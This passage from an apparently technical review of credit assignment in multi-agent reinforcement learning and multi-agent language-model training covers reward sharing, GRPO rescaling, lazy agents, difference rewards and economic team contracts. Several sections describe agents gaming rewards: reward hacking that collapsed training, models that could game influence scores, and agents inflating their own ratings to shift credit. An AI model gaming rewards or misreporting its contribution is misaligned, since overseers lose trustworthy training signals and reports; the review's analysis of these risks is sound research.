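To check whether incentives had caused the selfishness, Willis and colleagues mixed agents trained to cooperate with agents trained to be selfish. In Commons Harvest, the group gained from every additional cooperator, but an agent always earned more by using the selfish policy. Even agents that knew exactly what their actions did would therefore have overpicked.

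In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly reduced the total reward, although the game looked like the same kind of problem. A green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4, but eating it makes more green mushrooms grow, and the eater benefits later when others eat those. When PPO trained all five players together from the start, they ate almost only red mushrooms, even though each would have earned more by switching to green. They had not learned about a reward that arrives many steps later. Adding players gradually fixed this without any reward sharing.

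Agents in Commons Harvest also had trouble learning. Even when every agent in effect received the full team reward, seven agents collected less than one agent working alone, though they could have matched it if six of them had stayed in an empty corner.

Willis and colleagues then trained groups that started from single-agent skills, so they had no selfish habits to unlearn. Groups trained at the estimated level did better than groups trained on the full team reward, perhaps because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can see the effects of its own actions more clearly. The table gives only weak support for this, since the totals at the estimated level and at the smaller fractions are too close to tell apart with five runs.

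### A shared reward with private costs

In reward exchange, agents pass on their losses along with their gains. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) study teams in which every agent receives the whole shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort.

Two robots push an object towards a target at a distance of 1. If they push a₁ and a₂, the shared reward is −½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)², and each robot bears a private cost of half the square of its own push. As robot 1 pushes harder, its reward rises at the rate 1 − a₁ − a₂ and its cost at the rate a₁. The same is true for robot 2 with its own push, so the two rates are equal for both robots when each pushes 1/3, and the object stops two thirds of the way to the target.

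Whether a push of 1/3 is too little depends on how many owners benefit from reaching the target. If one owner runs both robots, 1/3 is efficient, and the robots should stop short because the effort of covering the last stretch outweighs the benefit. If the robots have different owners who both value the result, the marginal value of force to the two owners together is 2(1 − a₁ − a₂). The efficient push is then 0.4, and 1/3 is underinvestment because neither robot's push reflects the other owner's benefit.

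| Push of each robot | Distance covered | Each robot's reward minus its own cost | Goal counted once, minus both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.111 | −0.167 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.100 | −0.180 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.125 | −0.250 |

Qu and colleagues add *strategic risk aversion*, meaning caution about what a partner might do. Each robot plans as though an adversary could make its partner behave worse, at a price that rises as the imagined behaviour departs from the partner's real behaviour. A number τ measures the robot's caution, and ε measures how much randomness the robots put into their own actions. Each robot's average push becomes

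1/(3 − τε/2)

When τε = 1, each robot pushes 0.4 but plans as though its partner will push only 0.2. That seems to leave it 0.8 of the distance, and its best choice is half of that, or 0.4. Randomness matters because a weak push is more plausible from an erratic partner.

Caution raises effort here by changing what a robot expects its effort to be worth, without changing the reward rule or making any signal clearer. The right amount of caution depends on the problem. As τε approaches 2, each push approaches 0.5, which is too much under either way of counting. Qu and colleagues prove that the average shared reward keeps rising with caution in a class of games like this one, but that reward leaves out the agents' costs.

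Qu and colleagues also prove that in symmetric two-player games with a finite set of actions, enough caution removes equilibria in which one agent works much harder than the other. An agent that relies on its partner has the most to lose if the partner stops, so a cautious agent does some of the work itself. In their example, both agents receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. The unequal equilibria disappear as the agents become more cautious. But one worker is efficient here, because a second adds a cost of 0.4 without increasing the reward. Qu and colleagues define free-riding as a difference between the agents' costs, so the proof doesn't show that the more equal effort is efficient.

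The spare effort protects against failure when agents have to work with partners they have never met. When two agents are paired and each has learned to leave the job to its partner, neither does it.

### Benchmark results for cautious agents

For larger problems, Qu and colleagues train an adversary alongside each agent. The adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's return, but is penalized for deviating from the partner's actual policy. They compare this method with independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately without an adversary, and give both the same number of interactions with the environment.

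The first test was a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Both agents received a reward of 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put it in the pot, but each agent lost 0.2 for a move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs with independent PPO, one agent learned to stay still while its partner did the work. When Qu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, the score varied widely, depending on which roles the two had learned. With the cautious method, both agents worked, the pairs scored higher, and changing partners made almost no difference. Incentives can help explain the idle agents, since an agent that moves bears the whole penalty for moving but shares the reward.

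In a game of tag, two chasers shared a reward of 1 whenever either caught a runner. Chasers trained with independent PPO did well in training, though their effort was uneven, and did much worse against a new runner. Running didn't reduce a chaser's reward, so a penalty for effort doesn't explain the unevenness. Cautious chasers did slightly worse in training, but their performance fell much less when the runner or partner changed. In a simulated warehouse, Qu and colleagues trained four robots and then tested larger groups of up to ten. Robots trained with independent PPO quickly made fewer deliveries as collisions increased, while the cautious robots kept delivering more.

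The last test used language models from the Qwen family, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Two models debated grade-school maths problems, and a problem counted as solved only if both ended with the right answer:

| Sizes of the two models (billions of parameters) | Independent PPO | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
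| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |

The cautious models also did 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points better with an untrained Llama model as their partner. Debates that began with one model right ended more often with both right and less often with neither. A model that has practised against a misleading partner is harder to talk out of a correct answer, but this gain in robustness gives little evidence about whether the models had been holding back effort.

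### When many agents share one reward

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) described two ways that learning from a shared reward can go wrong, neither of which involves a cost of effort.

An agent that learns separately from its teammates may credit its own latest action for rewards that came from something they did out of its sight. A single learner that controls the whole team can produce what Sunehag and colleagues called a "lazy agent". Suppose a two-player football team is rewarded for each goal it scores, and one player has become the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player tries to score, so training teaches that player to stop shooting, and it never gets the practice it needs to become useful.

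To fix this, they estimated the team's future reward as a sum of terms, one per agent, each depending only on what that agent has seen and done. Training adjusts the terms until their sum matches the team's reward. When one agent's observations don't predict a reward, training tends to assign that reward to a teammate's term. In two-player maze tasks, this method did much better than separate learning or a single central learner. The agents still worked for the team's total, so the improvement came from a clearer learning signal rather than a larger share of the reward.

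*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an estimate of an agent's difference reward in teams of different sizes. Before training, the noise in that estimate was 41% of the noise in the shared reward for teams of three, 15% for teams of six and 9% for teams of nine. A less noisy signal did not improve training in teams of three, but in teams of nine, an agent trained on a less noisy signal beat its counterpart trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the nine-agent test, every signal had the same average effect on learning, so only noise can explain the difference.

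In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, Li and Li (2026) found a much larger effect of scale. Their simulated drones fly around a grid, carry out jobs such as inspecting wind turbines, and must return before their batteries run out. Each job takes one to five steps of work, and several drones can work on the same job. The shared reward gives all drones the same amount at each step. The individual reward gives each drone credit for the progress made by its own action, plus a bonus for its remaining battery when the mission succeeds.

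On a 5-by-5 grid with two to ten drones, the two rewards led to similar success rates, though drones with the individual reward finished in fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid and added drones to keep the density of jobs constant:

| Grid | Drones | Success with individual reward | Success with shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 10 | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| 6 by 6 to 8 by 8 | 15 to 26 | Close to 100% | Falls sharply as the grid grows |

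On the larger grids, drones with the shared reward used nearly all of the 600 steps allowed, a sign that they had not learned the task. Li and Li attribute this to the blurred signal. That is plausible, but the drones had farther to fly as well as more teammates, and Li and Li chose the training settings using the individual-reward version, so the blurred signal may not be the only cause.

Also, the individual reward in this study is the whole value of each step of work a drone completes, not a fraction of the team's reward. That value is close to the drone's marginal contribution because the work rarely depends on other agents. The result therefore supports using difference rewards to reduce noise more than it supports giving agents a small share of the team's reward.

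Rewarding agents individually can do harm when one agent's work is useful only if another agent builds on it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* tested this in an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. Training included small bonuses for steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot. The pair never learned to cooperate when only the chef that performed the step received the bonus, but did when the same bonus was split equally between them. Individual bonuses linked reward more directly to action, but they failed because they gave the supplier no incentive to pass ingredients.

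A shared reward can also work in larger teams. Zarov and colleagues' review of earlier work notes that independent PPO matched methods with special credit assignment on the same tasks from the strategy game StarCraft. It was trained on the team reward alone, and all agents shared one set of parameters. In a hide-and-seek game, agents trained on a team reward learned to divide the labour. Sharing parameters may help because every agent's experience then trains the same policy, so no agent goes without training.

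### Dividing a penalty

Teams share limits as well as rewards. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor must not collide, but this rule does not specify which one should wait. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide the penalty for breaking a shared limit, a version of the credit problem in which agents share blame instead of reward.

A common way to enforce a limit during training is to put a price on the shared cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The price rises while the team exceeds its limit and falls while the team stays under it. Cao and colleagues give agent i a share ρᵢ of the responsibility, with the shares adding up to 1, and train it on

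its own reward − N·λ·ρᵢ × (the shared cost)

where N is the number of agents. With equal shares, ρᵢ is 1/N and every agent faces the full price λ. "Equal shares" therefore means that each agent bears the whole penalty, much as each agent receives the whole of a shared reward. Charging everyone λ/N would not weaken the incentive for long, because the price would keep rising until the team met its limit. A fixed team reward has no such correction.

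A common price often divides the burden well. Suppose two agents must together cut their electricity use by 1 unit, and a cut of x costs the first agent x²/2 and the second 3x²/2. At price λ, the first cuts λ and the second λ/3, so the price settles at 0.75 and the cuts at 0.75 and 0.25. This division has the lowest total cost. In one of their examples, Cao and colleagues likewise find that equal shares are best if everyone's reward counts equally.

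Unequal shares can help when agents also affect one another's rewards directly, since the common price takes no account of those effects. They can also help when agents have not learned their best responses. The method that Cao and colleagues propose runs several copies of the training process a few updates ahead, estimates how the agents' total reward would respond to a change in the shares, adjusts the shares and discards the copies. They tested it on four tasks:

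| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, learned shares | Shared cost, equal / learned / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings (thousands) | 3 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 / 28.73 / 28.76 |
| Managing stock (millions) | 400 | −596.31 | −591.36 | 21.51 / 21.30 / 20.35 |
| Harvesting apples | 7 | 42.73 | 50.27 | 33.24 / 36.82 / 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 64.26 | 1.017 / 0.890 / 1.00 |

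Learned shares had the highest average reward in every task, but there were only three runs per task (six for driving), and the results varied a lot. In the driving task, the two methods' average rewards differed by 14.5, while the standard deviation was about 20 for each. In the stock-management task, both methods met a second limit, but neither met the one in the table. Learning the shares also takes extra computation for the copies, and the results depend on the settings. Of six nearby settings that Cao and colleagues tried on the building task, three gave a lower total reward than equal shares.

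In the building task, three buildings shared a limit on electricity, and each earned reward for staying near its target temperature. In one run, under equal shares, the first building was too cold for 314 of 719 steps. Cooling less would have made it more comfortable, even with no penalty for electricity, so it already had the right incentive but had not learned to act on it. The learned shares gave this building 39.5% of the responsibility, and it cooled less. Its own comfort accounted for about nine tenths of the total improvement in that run.

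## Credit in teams of language models trained together

Language models usually learn with a method that rescales rewards, and this changes what happens when a designer cuts an agent's share. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's reward R then gets the same adjustment that Jha and colleagues applied to their eight teams, based on the group's average R̄ and standard deviation σ:

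A = (R − R̄) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, A, is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative.

### When the rescaling cancels a share

As the earlier example of cutting every reward to a quarter showed, this adjustment cancels a fixed share θ of team value V if the reward contains nothing else:

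θ(V − V̄) / θσ = (V − V̄) / σ

*GDPO* (2026) describes this property as a loss of information, because two attempts with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two attempts with 0 and 2.

An agent's share of the team reward cancels out only if it is the same in every attempt and the algorithm rescales each agent's rewards separately. The share must also be above zero, because rescaling a reward of zero still gives zero. In the kitchen task of *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, removing the supplying chef's share cut the pair's score by 65 points to 0.4.

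The share stops cancelling once the same reward also includes a cost. Suppose a check costs the agent 0.40 and raises team value from 0 to 1, and the agent runs it in two attempts out of four:

| Reward | With the check | Without it | Advantage of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of team value | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A quarter of team value | 0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| All of team value, minus cost | 0.60 | 0 | +1 |
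| A quarter of team value, minus cost | −0.15 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, training discourages the check as strongly as it encourages it in the other three. Even with a share of 39%, where checking leaves the agent only 0.01 worse off, the advantage would be −1. In a real group, luck and other choices also affect the rewards, so the shift from encouraging to discouraging the check would be less abrupt. But under GRPO, a fractional share lowers effort only when the same reward includes a penalty for effort.

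*CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO rescales a sum of rewards while preserving the relative weights of its parts. *GDPO* rescales each part separately before adding them. In the example, the value of the check would then contribute +1 and its cost −1, for a total of zero. The agent's share would cancel even though the check has a cost, but the size of that cost would cancel too, so a check costing 0.01 would look no better than one costing 0.40. For the size of the cost to matter, a designer would have to weight the parts after rescaling them.

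*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a small reward term can matter. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a far smaller reward, multiplied by a coefficient, for getting better at predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward came from the small term, and GRPO scaled them up by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, but removing the division did.

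A token penalty could have a similar effect in a team. If all the teams in a group succeed, their rewards differ only because of the number of tokens they used, so GRPO pushes them at full strength towards using fewer, however small the penalty per token. The same would happen when all the teams fail, if the penalty also applied to failed teams. Jha and colleagues avoided that second problem by giving every failed team a reward of zero.

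### A lazy agent with an undivided reward

In a survey of multi-agent training, Zhang lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures. An agent can be lazy even when it doesn't receive a small share of the reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a lazy agent in a team where both agents received the whole reward and neither was penalized for effort.

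One study examined ReMA, an existing system in which a planning agent breaks a maths problem into steps and a reasoning agent carries them out. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. ReMA gives every turn of their conversation the same advantage, based on whether the final answer is right.

In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planning agent did the whole calculation itself and allowed for the repeated L but not the repeated E. The reasoning agent sent back a blank reply. After the planning agent declared the work finished, the reasoning agent gave the planning agent's answer of 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260.

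Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the pair on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA and told not to give trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with the revised method, Dr. MAMR | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it is weak evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence of laziness by measuring each agent's influence. They blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages affected the predictions. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planning agent's grew.

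Since both agents received the full reward, a small share of the reward cannot explain this. They also ran on the same weights, so no separate reasoning agent could gain by leaving work to its partner. The cause must lie in how training turned the reward into weight updates.

Zhang and colleagues blame a step that divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer with an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter conversation and 1/4 in the longer one, so training reinforces a move that leads to the shorter conversation twice as strongly as one that leads to the longer. Conversations with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns during the first 20 training steps.

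But the same weights apply to failures. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a short failure receives a larger penalty than a long one, although they write that the penalty is smaller. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, so if short and long conversations succeed equally often, the extra reward for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures tend to cancel. The division favours short conversations only where short and long conversations both do better than the group average, for example after a good opening.

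The division seems to hurt accuracy in practice, though the theorem by Zhang and colleagues only partly explains why. When they put the division back into their revised method, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.0% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and from 52.3% to 47.9% on the harder OlympiadBench.

### Rewarding influence

Removing the division did not fully eliminate the laziness, so Zhang and colleagues also rewarded messages for their influence. They measure a message's influence by how much hiding it changes the probability of the next message. They average this over messages from other attempts that express nearly the same idea, so that the score depends less on exact wording. They call the measure "Shapley-inspired", but it does not compare groups of agents.

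The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, so the most influential messages would get the lowest scores. This is probably a misprint, because the reasoning agent's influence rose steadily during training with the formula.

The revised method also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The advantage of each message is then

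outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

with each part rescaled separately. Across seven maths benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.4% with this method and 52.0% with ReMA. The same model trained to work alone averaged 55.1%. Without the influence reward, accuracy on AMC23 fell to 52.5% and on OlympiadBench to 45.3%. The comparison with ReMA is not entirely clean, because the revised method began with extra training on worked examples of restarting.

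An agent can influence its partner without being useful. In the "ELLIPSE" problem, the planning agent's wrong answer determined the final reply. An agent could also score highly by telling its partner to begin with a particular phrase that the partner would otherwise be unlikely to write. The outcome carries ten times the weight of influence, which limits such tricks. But if all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, the outcome part is zero, and only influence and restarts determine what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues report no test for this kind of gaming.

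They tried crediting each turn more directly by having a separate model score the quality of the reasoning. Training collapsed within 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. However, their printed formula adds the quality score to a ratio of probabilities in the update rule rather than to the reward, so the collapse may have had another cause.

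### Comparing the team's answer with the Solver's own

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies difference rewards to a pair of language models. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with

Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone)

CCPO draws the Solver's lone answer independently of what the Thinker has just written. The paper proves that, under this condition, subtracting the lone result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. Like other difference rewards, Δ gives the Thinker the same incentive as a shared reward, though its signal can be clearer. The proof guarantees less noise only if the Solver's lone result is a better baseline than zero.

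GRPO makes that comparison less relevant because it already subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose the Solver succeeds 80% of the time with good notes, 40% with poor notes and 50% alone. Under either rule, the average reward is 0.4 higher with good notes than with poor ones. With good notes, the variance of the shared reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Subtracting the result of a separate attempt by the Solver alone adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance, so Δ is noisier. Averaging many lone attempts would remove the extra noise, but the baseline would then be the same for the whole group, and GRPO would subtract it out.

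Moghaddasi's wildfire replays reduced noise because each one repeated the same random events, which the Solver's lone attempts do not do. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* notes that whether a baseline of this general kind lowers variance in practice is an empirical question.

CCPO changes the Solver's incentive more clearly. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so CCPO bases the Solver's reward on both the team's result and the Solver's result alone, with more weight on the team's result when the Thinker has been helping. The Solver therefore has a reason to get better at working alone. After training with CCPO, the Qwen2.5 7B Solver scored 76.0% on MATH500 without the Thinker and 77.6% with it. A whole team trained on the shared reward scored 75.4%.

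Each cell in the next table gives accuracy with the shared reward, then with CCPO:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 / 61.0 | 20.0 / 35.0 | 43.9 / 41.6 | 13.6 / 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 / 53.4 | 25.0 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 39.5 | 16.5 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 / 77.6 | 57.5 / 45.0 | 57.7 / 59.7 | 24.6 / 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 / 79.4 | 42.5 / 52.5 | 58.7 / 57.4 | 26.8 / 27.9 |

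CCPO improved all four models on both MinervaMath and MATH500, with MATH500 gains of 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. The other results were mixed, and on AMC23 one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0%, a difference of five problems. Each figure comes from a single run. CCPO also needs extra attempts by the Solver, and the shared-reward teams did not get equivalent extra computing power. With GSPO, a related training method, CCPO lowered the MATH500 accuracy of another model, Olmo 3 7B, from 87.0% to 84.4%.

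### Ratings from the agents themselves

The same paper proposes a cheaper method, SEPO, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. SEPO averages each agent's own rating with its partner's rating of it, then divides by the total for both agents, so that their weights add up to 1. An agent's bonus is its weight in this attempt minus its average weight over the group. Its reward is

- 1 + 0.2 × bonus if the answer is right
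- −1 − 0.2 × bonus if the answer is wrong

The two bonuses add up to zero, so both agents receive the whole team result, and the ratings move a small amount of credit or blame from one to the other. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

The limit of 0.2 protects less than it appears to because of the effect Wang found. When all attempts in a group are right, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and the training method enlarges those differences. Suppose honest ratings in three correct attempts give the Thinker a weight of 0.5. In a fourth correct attempt, the Thinker rates itself higher and the Solver lower, which raises the Thinker's weight to 0.75. Its reward is only 0.05 higher than in the others, but its advantage is 1.73, compared with −0.58 for each honest attempt. Reducing the factor of 0.2 to 0.02 would leave those advantages unchanged.

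When the answer is wrong, an agent that inflated its own rating takes more of the blame because its weight is larger. An agent therefore gains by rating itself highly when it expects the answer to be right and poorly when it expects the answer to be wrong. Such ratings would reflect its confidence in the answer more than its contribution. The paper warns that agents may exploit the ratings, but it does not test whether they did.

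SEPO did about as well as the shared reward in most tests. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 57.8% to 59.2% and left Olmo 3 7B's at 87.0%. When the two models worked together, SEPO raised their accuracy on AMC23 from 72.5% to 82.5% but lowered it on MinervaMath from 27.9% to 25.4%.

### Individual credit on top of a shared reward

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. All of them are the same model with different instructions. Each agent's reward is

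0.9 × team success + 0.9 × its own credit + 0.1 × its share of valid tool calls

A worker's credit is the team's success, 1 or 0, minus the success of the same run with that worker's output hidden. Although the paper describes this as an approximation of Shapley credit, it is a difference reward because it removes one worker at a time from the full team. Two workers that find the same necessary fact therefore get no credit.

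The shared part already rewards a worker for turning a failure into a success. The added credit doubles that reward, from 0.9 to 1.8, and distinguishes a worker that changed the result from one that was only on a successful team.

Hiding the planner would leave no run to score, so SHARP calculates its credit from the workers':

planner's credit = λ × average over workers of max(worker's credit, 0)

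where λ is a scaling factor. In a failed run, no worker can have a positive credit, so the planner gets none. In a successful run, its credit is λ times the fraction of workers that the team could not have done without. A planner that could have answered alone earns no credit, while one that relies on a single indispensable worker earns λ. If it hires a second worker to repeat the first one's search as a safeguard, neither is indispensable and its credit falls to zero. The rule discourages waste, but it also rewards a planner for depending on its workers and penalises useful redundancy.

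The credits also depend on answers being marked correctly. One question in the paper asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker's report hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this as a case of a harmful worker, although the worker was right.

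On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, the credits for planner and workers helped more together than separately:

| Who receives individual credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00% |
| The planner | 47.60% |
| The workers | 48.00% |
| Both | 50.76% |

If the separate gains had added up, accuracy with both would have been 48.6%. The test set has only 200 questions, so the extra gain is about four questions.

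SHARP averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks, and MATPO, the best method that used only a shared reward, averaged 30.81. More than half of that improvement came from MuSiQue, the only one of the four that SHARP trained on. On FRAMES, the two methods scored almost the same, 37.29 and 37.10. Calculating credit for every worker nearly doubled the training time for each batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens to answer a question. The results do not show how well the shared reward would have done with the extra training time.

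### Credits that add up to the team's score

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes dividing a successful team's score by actual Shapley credit, for example among a planner, a database agent and an analyst. The proposal then splits an agent's credit φ among its k messages. A judge labels each message +1 if it furthers the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it does neither. A message with label s receives

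φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)]

where s̄ is the agent's average label and λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has a credit of 0.4 and sends four messages with labels +1, 0, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, they receive 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.4.

SHARP and CCPO do not make the agents' credits add up to the team's score. If all three agents are necessary, giving each a third of the score would lead each to do too little, but under GRPO this would happen only if the same reward also included a token cost. The paper also argues that duplicated work earns almost no credit. This is true when credit is an agent's marginal contribution to the full team, but not when it is the Shapley value, which gave the three identical bug hunters 30 each.

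When a team fails, the credits would have to add up to zero and would give little information about what went wrong. The proposed method instead looks for the first message that put the run off track and trains the model to prefer a corrected version. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn credit. To find the error quickly, the paper suggests a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the run left to examine. This is reliable only if a run stays off track after its first error, so the search could miss that error if the team repairs it and then makes another. The paper leaves experiments for future work.

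### Teams that learned without individual credit

Avalon-M1 shows that a team can learn useful cooperation without any of these methods. Zarov and colleagues trained their simulated firm on one undivided signal, as ReMA does, but the firm's agents began to check one another's work more often. During training, the share of runs that included a review by a colleague rose from 40% to 67%, and the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

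After training, an organisation with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. Much of that advantage came from using more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues let the single agent generate as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long. Training also penalised the organisation for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed, so it did not learn from its results alone.

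Zarov and colleagues dealt with the noisy signal by using a lot of data for each update, sampling 16 attempts at each task and increasing the batch size from 200 tasks to as many as 900. They doubt that this alone would be enough for teams of hundreds of agents. They lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so they could not measure how much training as a team had helped.

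## Contracts that restore full effort and the ways to exploit them

Holmström's theorem assumes that payments depend only on team value and always add up to it, and that agents value money linearly and choose definite effort levels. Economists have designed contracts that restore full or nearly full effort by dropping one of these conditions, but most of them also let someone profit at the team's expense. Some of these exploits need agents that can make side deals, renegotiate or refuse terms. Others can also appear when the "contract" is only a reward rule used in training.

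### A group penalty

Holmström's remedy was to let the team lose some of its output. In the version Border gives, each agent receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short.

In the running example with g = 0.5, suppose each agent receives 3 if V reaches 6. Full effort costs an agent 2 and leaves it with 1. If it does even slightly less, it loses the whole 3, so its best alternative is to do nothing and end up with 0. Full effort is therefore an equilibrium.

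No effort at all is also an equilibrium. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 would have to exert 6 to reach the target alone, at a cost of 18 for a bonus of 3. There are many uneven equilibria too, because any pair of efforts that produces exactly 6 is stable as long as neither agent's cost exceeds its bonus. For example, one agent can exert 1.6 and the other 2.44, which leaves them with net payoffs of 1.72 and 0.01.

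As with difference rewards, learning agents may settle into the bad equilibrium. If two agents each start with an effort of 1, together they produce 2.5. That is too far below 6 for small changes in their behaviour to earn the bonus, so training pushes their effort towards zero.

Renegotiation creates another problem. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that once output has fallen short, all the members would like to abandon the contract and share what was produced. If V is 5.99, both agents would rather split it than lose it. If they expect to do that, they face an equal split from the start, and each exerts an effort of only 2/3.

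Holmström suggested giving the forfeited output to an outsider, who would then oppose any renegotiation. But the outsider gains when the team fails. Suppose agent 2 works fully and agent 1 cuts its effort from 2 to 1.99. V drops to 5.98, all of which goes to the outsider, and neither agent receives a bonus. Agent 1 would do this for any bribe above 2.98, so the outsider could keep as much as 3. Agent 2 loses the 2 that its effort cost, and if it expects this, it will not work at all.

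Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that firms rely more on supervision than on group penalties, even though supervision costs more, because the outsider is also subject to moral hazard. One possible solution is to send the forfeited output to somebody who has no contact with the team. Legros mentions a charity, but doubts that partners would give up their property and notes that real partnerships generally share all their profit.

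In training, nobody has to receive the forfeited reward. The program records a zero, and the agents cannot renegotiate it or take a bribe.

### The full value minus a fee

A gentler contract gives each agent the whole of V and charges it a fixed fee of 3. The fee does not change incentives, so in the running example both agents exert effort of 2, and each ends up with 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. A small shortfall in V reduces each agent's reward only slightly, so bad luck does less damage than under the group penalty.

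The outsider takes in V and two fees of 3 and pays out 2V, keeping 6 − V. This is zero when both agents work fully and rises as V falls. If agent 1 does nothing while agent 2 exerts effort of 2, V falls to 2 and the outsider makes 4. Agent 1's own payoff falls from 1 to −1, so a bribe of 3 from the outsider would leave both better off, agent 1 with 2 and the outsider with 1, while agent 2 would end up with −3.

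The two agents can also exploit the outsider. If both exert e, their joint payoff is 2V − 6 − e², which simplifies to 4e − 6. It keeps rising with effort:

| Effort of each agent | Team value | Agents' joint payoff | Outsider's payoff | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 6 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The outsider can prevent this by capping each agent's pay at 6 before the fee. The cap leaves incentives unchanged below the efficient level, but setting it requires knowing that level.

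Overwork of this kind can arise in training without any agreement between the agents if the algorithm credits every action with the sum of the agents' rewards, because that sum counts V twice and each agent's cost only once. Crediting each agent's actions only with that agent's own reward avoids this. The fee cancels out in training, like any other constant.

Outside training, an agent can refuse to pay the fee. It may refuse because it expects its partner to do nothing, in which case the best it can do under the contract is exert 1 and end up with 1 − 3 − 0.5 = −2.5. It may also refuse because it misjudges the work. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) warns that a principal (the party that sets the contract) who ignores an agent's mistaken beliefs may offer poor terms or have them rejected. For example, an agent that wrongly believes g is zero expects both agents to exert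 1 and V to be 2. It would reject the contract because it expects to lose 1.5, when it would actually gain 1.

### A team member in the outsider's place

*Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams* (Kirstein and Cooter, 2006) examines whether a team could do without an outsider by making one member the "anti-sharer". This member collects a fixed payment from each of the others, receives the team's output, and pays each of them the full value of that output.

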